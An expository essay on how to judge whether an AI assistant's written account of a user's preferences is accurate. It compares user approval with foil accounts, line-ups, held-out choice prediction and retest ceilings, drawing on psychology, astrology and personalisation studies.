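The easygoing users are worse at telling accurate accounts from inaccurate ones, and they also lean more heavily towards agreeing. Without that leaning, but with the same ability to tell accounts apart, they would approve about 71% of accurate accounts and 29% of inaccurate ones. A "yes" would then raise the probability of accuracy from 50% to 71%, instead of to 58%. A "no" would be weaker evidence than before, lowering the probability only to 29%, because they would reject more accurate accounts.

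So a company can get more informative approvals by making users pickier, even if they know themselves no better than before. But those users will also reject more of the accurate accounts. A rise in objections is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Vogel's instructions to look out for swapped faces, for example, more than halved the share of swaps that people missed. To find out whether people had become more observant or just more willing to report a swap, one also has to compare how often each group rejected the face they had really chosen.

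The formulas assume that the sense of fit follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of account. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers can't be used to test this assumption, but ratings can, because each point on the scale acts as a separate threshold. A company therefore learns more by asking for a rating from 1 to 7 than by offering a single button.

Stanislaw and Todorov also advise against pooling people who differ in sensitivity or bias. A false acceptance rate of 70% could mean that every user approves 70% of errors, or that 70% of users approve everything and the rest catch every mistake. In the second case, an approval is excellent evidence if it comes from a user who catches mistakes and worthless otherwise. To tell these users apart, a company has to show each of them several statements it knows to be wrong. With so few statements, some people will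 reject them all, which gives a false acceptance rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of statements, so someone who rejects four out of four gets a rate of 0.125.

### Giving people someone else's account

Companies seldom have independent records good enough to sort accurate accounts from inaccurate ones, but they can still measure how often users approve foil accounts. The easiest foil to obtain is an account of another user's preferences. Randomly chosen users see a stranger's account with the same layout, introduction and button as their own would have had. Their approval rate measures how much agreement an account gets from its style, presentation and whatever most people have in common.

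Psychologists worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies sold computer-written reports on psychiatric patients' answers to personality tests. Psychologists often checked the reports by asking the patients' clinicians whether they were accurate. James Butcher, who developed one of these systems, compared this to a policeman showing a witness a single photograph and asking whether this is the man, when a careful policeman would hold a line-up.

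Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, describes a study that added the missing photographs. Eight clinicians each judged pairs of reports, 86 pairs in all. One report in each pair came from the patient's own test and the other from a similar but different set of scores. The clinicians thought that one of the two came from an experimental version of the system, and didn't know which. The last column below gives the probability that a section is genuine once a clinician has called it accurate, starting from even odds:

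| Section of the report | Genuine, called accurate | Foil, called accurate | Probability it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test profile | 90% | 79% | 53% |
| Behavioural stability | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Relations with other people | 80% | 61% | 57% |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 59% |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 63% |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 63% |

Clinicians' approval was weaker evidence for the sections they approved most often than for the others. A company that ranked the sections by approval alone would have put them mostly in the wrong order.

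These judges were clinicians assessing their patients, and patients judging themselves might have done better or worse. The foils also came from similar scores, so parts of them were probably true, and a clinician who accepted those parts wasn't making a mistake. A stranger's hotel account can also be partly true of the user, since many people like quiet. The approval rate for strangers' accounts therefore overstates how often people accept false ones. Because some people's own accounts are wrong, the approval rate for those understates how often people approve accurate ones.

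Comparing a genuine report with a random one can make the genuine report seem more accurate than it is. In an earlier study by Catherine Green, which Moreland also reviews, 32 psychology students answered a test as if they were patients and then rated a genuine report and a randomly chosen one. They rated the genuine reports good or excellent more than three times as often as the random ones. This looks far better than the clinicians' results, but the students knew the theory behind the test and had just answered it themselves. A random report was also much easier to reject than one based on similar scores.

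*Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a stricter way to choose foils, though it tests a language model's output rather than people's approval. The researchers replaced records in a user's profile with other people's records that had closely matching content. They matched on what was known before the user acted, and left out any record without three good matches. For the travel assistant, that would mean finding guests who had searched for the same city, dates and price range, and swapping in their bookings. If a user still prefers her own account to one built this way, it isn't merely because the two accounts mention different cities.

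*Less Is Personal* acknowledges that matching limits the results to records that have a match. People with unusual tastes are likely to be the hardest to match, and they are also the people for whom a guess based on the average traveller is most often wrong.

A company can't show one customer an account drawn from another customer's private messages without permission, but it could write the foil from invented bookings, as long as they looked as messy as real ones.

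### Using a generic account as a baseline

The company can instead show everyone in the comparison group the same generic account. Since this account contains nothing that distinguishes one user from another, its approval rate is what an assistant could get without reading anyone's bookings. If 85% of users approve the generic account and 88% approve their own, using two years of data has raised approval by three percentage points.

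In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, 20 participants each saw ten workplace situations, with three unlabelled AI replies to each. The AI had written one reply from its inferred profile of the participant, one from the participant's own questionnaire answers, and one with no personal information. Participants ranked the replies by how well they matched the way they would communicate. Replies from the inferred profile came first 42.5% of the time, generic replies 32.5%, and those based on questionnaire answers 25%.

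On a five-point scale, participants gave replies based on their inferred profiles an average of 3.33 and generic replies 3.09. Without the generic replies for comparison, the researchers might have credited the profiles with the whole 3.33, even though a model that knew nothing about the person scored nearly as high. Even the small 0.24-point advantage may not have come from the ratings in the profiles, because the AI also had short examples of how the participant had behaved, and those details could have made the replies seem familiar.

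*Tailored to you* compared people's sense that a chatbot knew them with that of a control group, who talked to a model that wasn't personalised. The other participants talked to a model that either remembered their conversations or had a summary of their survey answers. They rated their models as more personalised than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations for memory and 0.79 for the survey summary. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the memory group would give a higher rating than a random person from the control group about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So people noticed the personalisation, but a high rating from one person was only modest evidence of it.

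A single judgement can be too noisy to show any difference. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no detectable link between whether an individual AI message was tailored to the reader's personality and how the reader rated it straight afterwards. People who had received a larger share of tailored messages saw the messages as more personalised overall. The effect may build up, or some people may respond better to such messages, but the study's design doesn't allow these explanations to be separated.

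Users who approve a generic account are usually right, so their approval rate shouldn't be used as the false acceptance rate in the likelihood ratio. A generic account can also be duller than a personal one, and readers may mark it down for that. For example, "You like a comfortable bed" is duller than "You'll walk an extra mile for a room on a courtyard". For a fair comparison, the generic account needs to be as long and detailed as the personal one, which is hard when its details have to suit everybody.

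### Planting errors in an accurate account

Style and detail are easier to hold constant if the researcher starts from the AI's account of the user and changes one or two statements. For example, "You value quiet over convenience" becomes "You value convenience over quiet". Users then judge each statement separately. Because the altered statements have the same author, tone and length as the others, any difference in approval should come from what they say.

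This design can also show which errors people catch. The researcher might reverse a preference for some users, exaggerate it for others, and for others keep the preference but invent the reason. To test omissions, the researcher can delete a statement and ask users what is missing. A company could then weight each false acceptance rate by how often its assistant makes that kind of error.

The design needs statements that were accurate to begin with. Suppose 20% of the assistant's original statements are wrong, and that reversing a wrong statement makes it right. Careful users, who approve 95% of accurate statements and 20% of inaccurate ones, would then approve 80% of the originals and 35% of the reversals. The company would calculate a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of the true 4.75, and so underestimate how well its users distinguish accurate statements from inaccurate ones. It can avoid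 this by planting errors only in statements that independent evidence, such as a clear pattern in the bookings, supports.

Reversing a statement can also make it more or less flattering. The opposite of "You plan your trips carefully" is less flattering, and a user might reject it for that reason without consulting her memory. Quiet and convenience are a better pair because few people would be ashamed of either. One way to choose such pairs is to ask other people beforehand how much they would like each statement to be true of them.

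A reversed statement may also contradict the rest of the account. If the next line mentions the user's love of courtyard rooms, she could spot the error from the inconsistency alone, even if she knew nothing about her own preferences. Once she has found one planted error, she may start looking for others, so her later answers are weaker evidence of how she would treat an ordinary account.

Researchers should always tell participants afterwards which statements were false, because Strandberg and colleagues found that a false answer can still affect people's opinions a week later.

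### Picking one's own account out of a line-up

Butcher's line-up can be run as an actual test. The user is shown her own account and two or more foils, all unlabelled, and asked which one describes her. Because she has to choose one, a general tendency to say "yes" can't help her choose correctly. With two foils, she has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, compared with one in two with a single foil.

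With one foil and the same assumptions as before, signal detection theory predicts that the share of correct choices will equal the proportion of the bell curve below d′ / √2. The invented easygoing users would pick the accurate account about 79% of the time and the careful ones about 96%. A choice between two accounts would therefore show a difference between the groups, even though both approved 95% of accurate accounts.

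Astrology has produced some of the best-designed line-ups. In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, Carlson (1983) had astrologers write personality descriptions from people's times and places of birth, then asked each person to pick their own from three. The same people also tried to pick out their own results from a standard personality test. Carlson recognised that some descriptions might simply be more appealing, and so gave each set of three to a control participant as well, none of whose own descriptions were in it. The table shows how often each group chose the description that belonged to the person in the main group:

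| | Main group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Astrologer's description | 33.7% | 44.7% |
| Personality test results | 44.6% | 42.0% |

For the astrologers' descriptions, the main group did no better than chance. In the bottom row, they picked their own test results 44.6% of the time, when chance was 33.3%, but people whose results weren't in the set picked the same ones almost as often. Without that control group, a researcher might have taken the 44.6% as a sign that people partly recognised their results.

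Carlson drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of the experiment, because people who can't recognise their real test results can't be expected to recognise a good horoscope either. The test results came as graphs of 18 scales, which may have been hard to read, and only 56 people in the main group made this choice. Participants also judged the astrologers' descriptions section by section, but nearly all ranked every section of their favourite description first, so Carlson discarded those answers. Asking about parts of an account doesn't help if people have already made up their minds about the whole.

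*Science versus the stars* (Wyman and Vyse, 2008) made the task easier by giving 52 students one real description and one bogus one. The students identified their personality test results more often than chance would predict, but not their astrological descriptions. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both, so it would have been much harder to tell the two kinds of description apart from ratings alone. Even with only one bogus alternative, students were well short of perfect at recognising results from a questionnaire they had filled in weeks earlier, as Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?* points out.

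A user can pick out the account written about her from a line-up even if it is inaccurate. She may have recognised one detail, such as a trip to Lisbon, in an account that is otherwise wrong, or picked the least bad of three poor descriptions. Removing names and places makes the first less likely, but it also removes some of the detail that is specific to her. Because she has to choose one, a line-up also can't measure how often she would approve a wrong account shown on its own, as it will be in the product.

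The quality of the writing can also determine which account is preferred. Moreland describes a study in which clinicians rated reports from one company, Behaviordyne, as poor and those from two competitors as better. When the researcher compared the reports with separate ratings of the patients, the order was reversed. The clinicians had complained about Behaviordyne's clumsy English. The study covered only three test profiles, so it is weak evidence about which company was best, but it is a good reason to have the same model write the real account and the foils.

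### Changing the pressure to agree

Other designs keep the account the same and change the question, to see how much of the approval depends on how the company asks for it.

The simplest method is to balance the wording. Half the users, chosen at random, say whether they agree that they value quiet over convenience, and the other half say whether they agree that they value convenience over quiet. If 90% agree with the first statement and 40% with the second, then at least 30% of users would have agreed with both. The two statements need to exclude each other, because someone who wants quiet on holiday and a nearby station on business trips could honestly agree with both.

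Questions about the account can be balanced in the same way. Some early surveys in Moreland's review asked clinicians whether a report gave a valid description of the patient, and also whether they agreed that "I could find little good in this report". Clinicians who agreed with both would have contradicted themselves. But people in a hurry misread negative wording, so a contradiction doesn't always come from a wish to please.

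Another survey in the same review took the opposite approach. David Lachar, who had written one of the systems, told clinicians to mark a paragraph accurate if they had no information about it. Some had spent only an hour with the patient, so they could have had almost no evidence for approving a paragraph about how the patient would respond to years of therapy. A company does something similar when it counts an AI's account of a user's preferences as confirmed because the user closed the window without changing anything. An "I can't tell" button would keep these answers separate from actual endorsements.

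Asking "Which of these eight statements is least like you?" pushes users to find fault rather than agree, and can reveal errors they had let pass, as Grassi and colleagues' later questions did. Nearly everyone will name a statement, even if the whole account is accurate, so the company needs to plant an error for comparison. If users chose at random, one in eight would pick the planted error. If 40% pick it, many users can tell it is wrong, whether or not they would have clicked "that's right".

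Offering people a way to criticise an account may not be enough. In one study in Moreland's review, clinicians could label a statement correct, incorrect, irrelevant, unclear, contradictory or "base rate" (true of most patients). They chose "correct" or "incorrect" 91% of the time. They could pick only one label, so they probably marked a statement "correct" if it was both correct and true of nearly everyone. Asking separately whether a statement is true and whether it is true of most people would avoid this.

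The company can also vary what it tells people about the account's source. Everyone reads the same account, but the company tells some people that an AI wrote it from two years of their messages and others that it is a guess from their age and country. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from what they were told about the source.

It can be reasonable for users to approve an account more often when the assistant says it has read their messages than when it says it is guessing, since an account based on their messages deserves more credit. To find out whether the extra credit does harm, the researcher also has to vary the account's accuracy. If the grander introduction raises approval of accurate and inaccurate accounts alike, it has mostly made users more willing to say yes, and the company would learn more from them by using a modest one. If the introduction makes no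 difference, users still may not be judging the content carefully, because they may be equally willing to accept a guess.

### What psychoanalysts and interviewers made of a "yes"

Psychoanalysts had to decide how much weight to give a patient's agreement long before anyone measured false acceptance. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) responds to a critic who had said that analysts play by the rule "Heads I win, tails you lose". The critic's charge was that analysts take a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as proof that it is right, and treat rejection as resistance, which they also take as proof. Under this rule, analysts would count an interpretation as confirmed whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of that confirmation would be 1 and it would provide no evidence.

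Freud replied that he took neither a "yes" nor a "no" at face value. A plain "yes" might mean that the patient recognised the truth, but it might also be meaningless, or a convenient way to keep something else hidden. He gave it weight only if the patient then produced new memories that completed and extended the interpretation. He gave a "no" even less weight, and thought it usually meant that the interpretation was incomplete.

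He is right to demand more than a "yes". A user who agrees that she values quiet, and adds that she once left a hotel in Leeds after one night because of road noise, gives the company a fact it can look up. But people can also find examples that fit a wrong account, since most travellers have left a noisy room at some point. The company would have to count how often users offer such examples in support of a foil.

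Freud should have worried more about this. He thought the danger of leading patients astray by suggestion had been "enormously exaggerated", and that a wrong interpretation left them unmoved. If that were true, his false acceptance rate would have been very low. But he recognised wrong interpretations partly by patients' lack of response, so he had no way to discover a wrong one that they had accepted.

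The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's central criticism of psychoanalysis concerned suggestion. He argued that an analyst's expectations can influence what patients remember and accept, so their agreement can't independently support the theory behind the interpretation. In a reply to a critic in The New York Review of Books, he also argued that Freud's reliance on patients' introspection to confirm interpretations conflicts with Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about how well people know the causes of their own behaviour. An AI's account is open to the same objection about suggestion when the assistant has talked with the user for months before asking whether she agrees with it.

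Researchers who conduct interviews use a gentler version of the practice, called member checking, in which they send transcripts or findings back to the people they interviewed and ask whether these are accurate and fit their experience. Birt and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, complain that published studies often just list it among their validation techniques without considering what it contributes, and propose a more thorough procedure. *The dual meaning of trustworthiness* observes that supervisors, editors and reviewers have come to think well of member checking although its tangible benefits remain unclear. It adds that the sociologist Howard Becker liked to give people the chance to read what he had written about them, but never made clear what he expected to get out of it.

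The article suggests that researchers may ask participants to review what was written about them to be more accurate or to treat them more ethically. An interviewer who wants to give people a say in how she describes them has done so once they have read the text and had a real opportunity to object. If she also cites their approval as evidence that her findings are right, she needs some reason to think they would have objected to wrong ones. She could get it by showing each participant two interpretations of the same interview that she considers plausible and asking which fits better and why. This requires no deception, and if a participant can't choose between them, approval of either one would have been weak evidence that it was right.

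## How can an account be tested without relying on the user's approval?

An accurate account of a user's preferences should help a stranger guess what she will choose. A company can therefore test the account without asking her opinion of it, as Spotify did when it used listeners' taste profiles to predict what they played later. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), an early study of written profiles, measured how well a model could predict people's ratings from their profiles.

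### Predicting held-out choices

The company first sets aside some of the user's choices, called held-out choices, which the assistant doesn't use to write the account. It has to collect them before she reads the account. A person or another AI model that knows nothing else about her then reads the account and predicts each held-out choice. The simplest score is the share of correct predictions.

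If the user has two years of bookings, the assistant could write the account from the first 18 months and the company could test it on the last six. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly builds AI personas from people's survey answers before 2023 and tests them on the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. But the last six months of bookings may partly reflect the assistant's recommendations. The company could avoid this by asking the user to choose between pairs of hotels in a short questionnaire, though people may choose differently when they aren't paying.

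Each pair of options should make the user give something up. If one hotel is quieter, cheaper and closer to the station, nearly everyone will choose it, and even a useless account will seem to predict well.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran a full test of this kind in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They divided each person's ratings of items such as political statements and toxic text into two parts. One language model wrote a "value profile" from the first part, and another used the profile to predict the second. The researchers trained the predicting model on half the people and tested it on the other half, so it had learned how to use profiles, but the profile was its only information about each person in the test. For comparison, they trained a copy that received no information about the person.

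Sorensen and colleagues scored the probability that the model gave to each person's actual answer:

Loss = −ln(probability given to the actual answer)

A probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22, 50% gives 0.69, and 5% gives 3.00. The model therefore does best if it is confident only with good reason. The information in a profile is the average loss without it minus the average loss with it.

The researchers also gave the predicting model the original ratings instead of the profile, so they could calculate how much of the ratings' information the profile kept. The best profiles kept more than 70% of it in each of the four large datasets. A company could run the same test with bookings. If the bookings predict a user's held-out choices well and the account doesn't, the assistant lost something important when it wrote the account. If neither predicts them, a better-written account is unlikely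 to help.

An easier check is to compare each statement in the account with the evidence. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) has a model infer a person's writing preferences and then judge whether the person's own writing confirms or contradicts each one. This should catch invented preferences, but almost anyone's writing would confirm a statement like "prefers clear sentences". Running the same check on strangers' writing would show which statements fit the user better than they fit other people.

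### The retest ceiling

Even an excellent account can't be expected to predict every choice a person makes, because people don't always choose the same way twice. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to allow for this inconsistency when judging AI simulations of individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, which is the retest ceiling for those questions.

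The 2024 version of the study became known for reporting that simulations based on the interviews were 85% accurate. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, that figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own retest rate, not the percentage of answers the simulations got right.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. The gap is the difference between 59.3%, the score from always giving the most common answer, and 79.5%, the participants' own score.

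| What the prediction used | Correct answers | Share of the retest ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| A summary of the interview | 68.7% | 86% | 47% |
| The full interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

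The second row shows a risk of relying on approval. Participants wrote these paragraphs themselves, so they could hardly have objected to them, but the paragraphs were almost no help in predicting their survey answers. The paragraphs were brief and covered people's backgrounds and personalities, while the survey asked about subjects like politics, religion and confidence in institutions. A person can sincerely approve a true description of themselves that leaves out what a company needs to know.

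The results for summaries are more encouraging for preference accounts. A model's bullet-point summaries of the interviews predicted people's answers almost as well as the full transcripts did.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) objected that the original interviews weren't public, so other researchers couldn't tell how closely they overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues report that they compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. Some of Park's team have founded a company that develops such simulations, which is another reason to want independent tests.

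### Why a generic baseline is needed

Suppose a model uses the travel assistant's account to predict a user's choices between pairs of hotels, and gets 68% right. With a generic account, it gets 64% right. The user repeats 80% of her own choices when asked again.

Share of the ceiling = 68 / 80 = 85%

Share of the gap closed = (68 − 64) / (80 − 64) = 25%

Both figures are correct, but the first is more flattering to the company. The generic account reaches 80% of the ceiling without using any information about her, so two years of bookings have added only five percentage points. The second figure measures only the improvement over what the company could have predicted without those bookings.

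Even 25% may be too high, because a model can predict someone's choices more often than she repeats them. If someone picks the quiet hotel at random 80% of the time, she will repeat her choice only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts "quiet" will be right 80% of the time. If all of our user's choices are equally changeable, a retest rate of 80% means that a perfect account could predict about 89% of them, and the assistant's account would have closed only 16% of the gap. If most of her choices are completely fixed and the rest are coin flips, a perfect account could predict only 80%.

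Detailed descriptions can also look useful when they make little difference. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected 29 studies in which 2,073 people chose between designs for things like apps and websites for *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*. They had AI models simulate the participants' choices using either detailed personas, which included demographics and personality, or generic ones with no features. The simulated choices differed reliably from the real ones in 44% of tasks with the detailed personas and 46% with the generic ones.

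Kuric and colleagues compared the choices of whole groups, though, and their main personas summarised an entire audience. Their result leaves open whether a detailed account of one person can predict that person's choices.

Studies of individuals often find the same problem. Peng and colleagues created AI "digital twins" of people from their answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. They scored each answer by how close it came to the person's, so missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 earned 0.833. Twins with all the personal information averaged 0.748, and twins given only demographics averaged 0.746. A model told nothing about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

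The full twins did better on a measure that compares people with each other. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's. It averaged 0.20 for full twins, 0.15 for demographic ones and 0.08 for the model given no information about the person. The personal information helped slightly to tell people apart.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) criticise dividing by the retest rate more directly. They re-examined an earlier study in which AI simulations had performed well by that measure. The simulations reached 89.0% of the retest rate, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%, so the share of the gap that the simulations closed was negative.

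Ahn and colleagues recommend subtracting the average answer to each question before scoring, so that the score reflects only how a person differs from others. This applies the idea behind distinctive accuracy to predictions. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, 61.2% of the variation in these differences was stable. The AI's predictions explained 5.3% of the variation, about an eleventh of what was possible.

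A prediction can be weak because the model makes poor use of the information about the person. When Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a simple statistical model that had learned from other people's answers to each question, it explained 15.4%. A travel company should likewise train its predictor on other users' accounts and choices, as Sorensen and colleagues did. Otherwise, the company may reject a good account because its predictor can't use it well.

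Park and colleagues' simulations clearly beat the most common answer, while these simulations did not beat the average. But Park's team used a newer model and richer material, and they counted exact matches, whereas scores based on closeness favour an average answer. The subject of the questions matters too. Ahn and colleagues found that the AI captured far more of what was distinctive about people's support for policies than about their answers to other questions. So if an account predicts a user's hotel choices well, the company shouldn't assume that it also describes what the user wants from a restaurant.

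Another useful baseline is how well a model predicts a person's judgements when given information about someone else. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had AI models predict individual people's judgements of how harmless a text was, using examples of each person's earlier judgements. With eight examples, the models were right 50.1% of the time, compared with 46.0% when the examples came from other people. With one example, using the person's own judgement rather than someone else's made no difference to accuracy.

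### Could outside judges replace the user?

A company might hope to avoid the user's suggestibility by asking other people whether an account, or a reply based on it, suits her. These judges have no stake in the answer, and the company can check whether several of them agree.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on a small scale. Six graduate students read a description of a user, such as a beginner who wanted clear explanations, and chose which of two AI replies to a programming task suited that user better. Some tasks were in their original form, and others had been rewritten to include the user's situation and requirements. Pairs of students agreed 94.4% of the time on the original tasks but 40.0% on the personalised ones. AI judges agreed with each other 90.9% of the time on the original tasks and 100% on the personalised ones.

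These results do not show that the AI judges were better. The users were invented, so nobody could say which judges were right. The researchers had also selected comparisons on which at least two of three AI judges agreed. There were no more than ten personalised comparisons, and the replies were so long that some students admitted to skimming them. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalised results inconclusive.

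Larger samples of judgements would help, but other studies suggest that small samples don't fully explain the difficulty. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people who compared personalised replies with generic ones agreed only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.31). *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that judges agreed more about which text had better content than about which came closer to a particular person's style.

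Agreement among observers doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ten strangers might all infer that a particular business traveller values convenience because she travels often, and all be wrong. In Morris and colleagues' study, observers who had watched someone make 100 choices still knew less about that person's priorities than the person did.

Outside judges are more useful when they have something definite to check. They can check the bookings to see whether "You usually choose quiet hotels" is true. They can also read the account and predict the user's held-out choices. The company can then score their predictions, so for this test it doesn't matter whether they find the account convincing.

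### A study that separates recognition, suggestibility and adoption

Using an account to predict choices it wasn't based on can show that it is accurate, but not why the user endorsed it. To find out why, a study has to record people's choices before and after they read an account, and include some accounts that are wrong.

Suppose researchers ask travellers to make 40 choices between a quieter hotel and a more convenient one. A week later, the travellers make another 40 similar choices, which gives a retest rate. An assistant writes an account of each traveller from their past bookings, without seeing these choices. The researchers keep only travellers who clearly lean one way and whose accounts have the direction right.

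They then divide the travellers at random into three groups. One group reads their own accounts. Another reads altered accounts, in which only the statement about quiet and convenience is reversed. Both groups rate how well each statement describes them. The third group spends the same time reading something unrelated. Everyone makes 40 new choices straight afterwards and 40 more six weeks later, and the researchers make sure that no booking site uses the accounts in the meantime.

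Each explanation of a "yes" predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Rating of the true statement | Rating of the reversed statement | Choices just after reading the reversed statement | Choices six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | High | Low | Same as with no account | Same as with no account |
| Suggestibility without a change of preference | High | High | Same as with no account | Same as with no account |
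| Temporary adoption | High | High | Closer to the reversed statement | Same as with no account |
| Lasting adoption | High | High | Closer to the reversed statement | Still closer to the reversed statement |

The researchers can use the ratings to distinguish recognition from the other explanations, but they need the later choices to separate suggestibility from adoption. Ratings of the true statement are high in every row, so the researchers would have learned very little by showing people only their own accounts.

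Real results would probably be a mixture. Here is an invented example for travellers who originally preferred quiet:

| | Own account | Altered account | No account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the statement about quiet and convenience | 90% | 50% | |
| Chose the quiet hotel before reading | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chose the quiet hotel just afterwards | 76% | 62% | 72% |
| Chose the quiet hotel six weeks later | 73% | 69% | 72% |

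Many travellers must have paid attention to what the statement said, since they approved the true version far more often than the reversed one. But half the travellers approved a false statement, so their approval is weak evidence.

A comparison group is necessary because even the travellers given no account chose quiet hotels slightly less often the second time. The researchers had selected people whose first choices leaned clearly one way, and some of them had leaned further than usual by chance. The altered account's effect is therefore the 10-percentage-point difference between 62% and 72%, not the full 13-point fall. Six weeks later, 3 points of that effect remained.

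As with missed face swaps, looking only at the travellers who approved the reversed statement could exaggerate its effect, so a fairer estimate starts with the whole group's average shift of 10 points. If the statement affected only the half who approved it, their average shift was 10 / 0.5, or 20 points. If it also affected some who rejected it, the average shift among those who approved was smaller.

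Travellers might also choose convenient hotels immediately after rating the account just to seem consistent with their rating. The researchers could test this by adding a group who read the altered account but don't rate it. If only the travellers who rated it changed their choices, then agreeing with the account mattered, not just reading it.

### How many people the study needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

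n = 16 × (s / d)²

Here d is the smallest difference between two groups that the researchers want to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the changes in people's choices. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

If s is 20 percentage points, detecting the immediate 10-point effect takes 64 people in each group, and detecting the lasting 3-point effect takes about 711. If a fifth of the travellers drop out before the last session, the researchers have to start with nearly 900 in each group, or about 2,700 in total. A study large enough to detect the immediate effect could easily miss the lasting one, leading researchers to wrongly conclude that the effect had disappeared.

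Asking for more choices per session reduces the number of people a test needs. Someone who picks quiet hotels 70% of the time won't pick exactly seven in every ten. This chance variation gives the changes a standard deviation of about 20 points with ten choices per session, but about 10 points with 40. With 40 choices, 178 people per group would be enough to detect the 3-point effect if chance were the only source of variation. In practice the number would be higher, because some people's preferences really do change more than others'.

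### Deceiving participants and changing their views

The altered accounts raise an ethical problem because the researchers would tell travellers that an account describes them after deliberately making part of it false. If the researchers admit this beforehand, the travellers will probably look for errors more carefully than ordinary users do, and the study will underestimate how often people accept wrong accounts.

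One compromise is to ask participants to agree in advance that the researchers may withhold or misstate some unspecified details until the end. This may make them a little more suspicious, but everyone receives the same warning, so the groups remain comparable.

Researchers may also be able to avoid planting errors. Suppose two models write accounts from the same bookings and disagree about whether a traveller values quiet or convenience. The researchers can show the traveller one account at random and truthfully say that an AI wrote it and may have made mistakes. They can then use the traveller's earlier choices to determine which account was more accurate. This study would cover only people the models disagree about, who may be harder to describe than most, but it would test errors that AI systems really make.

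To find out whether the false statement's influence lasts, the researchers have to delay the debriefing, but if they wait six weeks, some travellers may spend that time believing something false about themselves. Hall and colleagues debriefed participants on the first day when they tried to shift people's votes.

Hotel preferences are a sensible subject partly because a mistake does little harm: a traveller might book one noisy room. It would be much harder to justify telling people for six weeks that they don't really want to stop drinking, or that they care less about their partner than they thought. On topics like these, researchers should probably use only accounts they believe to be accurate, even though they will learn less.

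Telling people that a statement was false may not undo its effect, especially if they have since found their own reasons for believing it. A debriefing could show each traveller the reversed statement next to the choices they made before reading it. The researchers could then ask for a few more choices to check whether the effect has gone. They should also let people withdraw their data, since someone who agrees to a study about travel might not have agreed to one that tried to change their preferences.

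A company has a weaker justification for running the same test on its customers, because accepting a product's terms is not much like volunteering for an experiment. But it may already be showing some customers wrong accounts by accident, with no comparison group and without telling anyone afterwards, and it could study those mistakes first.

### Where prediction falls short

Prediction works badly as a test when a person's preferences aren't stable. If a user repeats only 66% of her choices and a generic account predicts 64% of them, a better account has almost no room to improve on it. The company can't tell a good account from a bad one, even with thousands of choices. The most accurate account might be "You don't have a settled preference between quiet and convenience". Counting correct predictions gives this account no credit, because it doesn't predict which hotel she will pick. Sorensen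 and colleagues' method does give it credit, because it penalizes a model that gives each hotel a 50% chance less than one that is confidently wrong half the time.

A high retest rate doesn't guarantee that someone has a single preference, because the preference may change with how the question is asked. An account could predict every choice that Lichtenstein and Slovic's student made between the two bets and still get his bids wrong. The retest rate also depends on how long the researchers wait. Someone who gives the same answers two weeks apart may want different hotels after having a child. If an account no longer predicts her choices, it may still have been accurate when the assistant wrote it.

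An account can also predict choices correctly while giving the wrong reason for them. For example, a user might book hotels on side streets because they are cheap. The account "You value quiet" would predict her bookings until her employer started paying and price stopped mattering to her. To catch this mistake, the held-out choices have to include some quiet, expensive hotels and some noisy, cheap ones.

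Accounts of what people want to want are the hardest to test. Someone who is trying to drink less may still go to the pub most Fridays. "You enjoy a drink after work" predicts his Fridays better than "You want to cut down on alcohol", but he might reasonably say that an assistant should act on the second. If a company kept only the accounts that best predicted behaviour, it would gradually build an assistant that helped people keep doing what they were trying to stop.

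What people say about themselves may also be a poor guide to what they do. Park and colleagues had participants play games in which they could keep real money or share it with others. Interviews and survey answers had improved predictions of participants' attitudes, but they did not improve predictions of their choices in these games. No simulation did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Their models also tended to behave more rationally than people, so the interviews may have contained useful information that the models didn't use.

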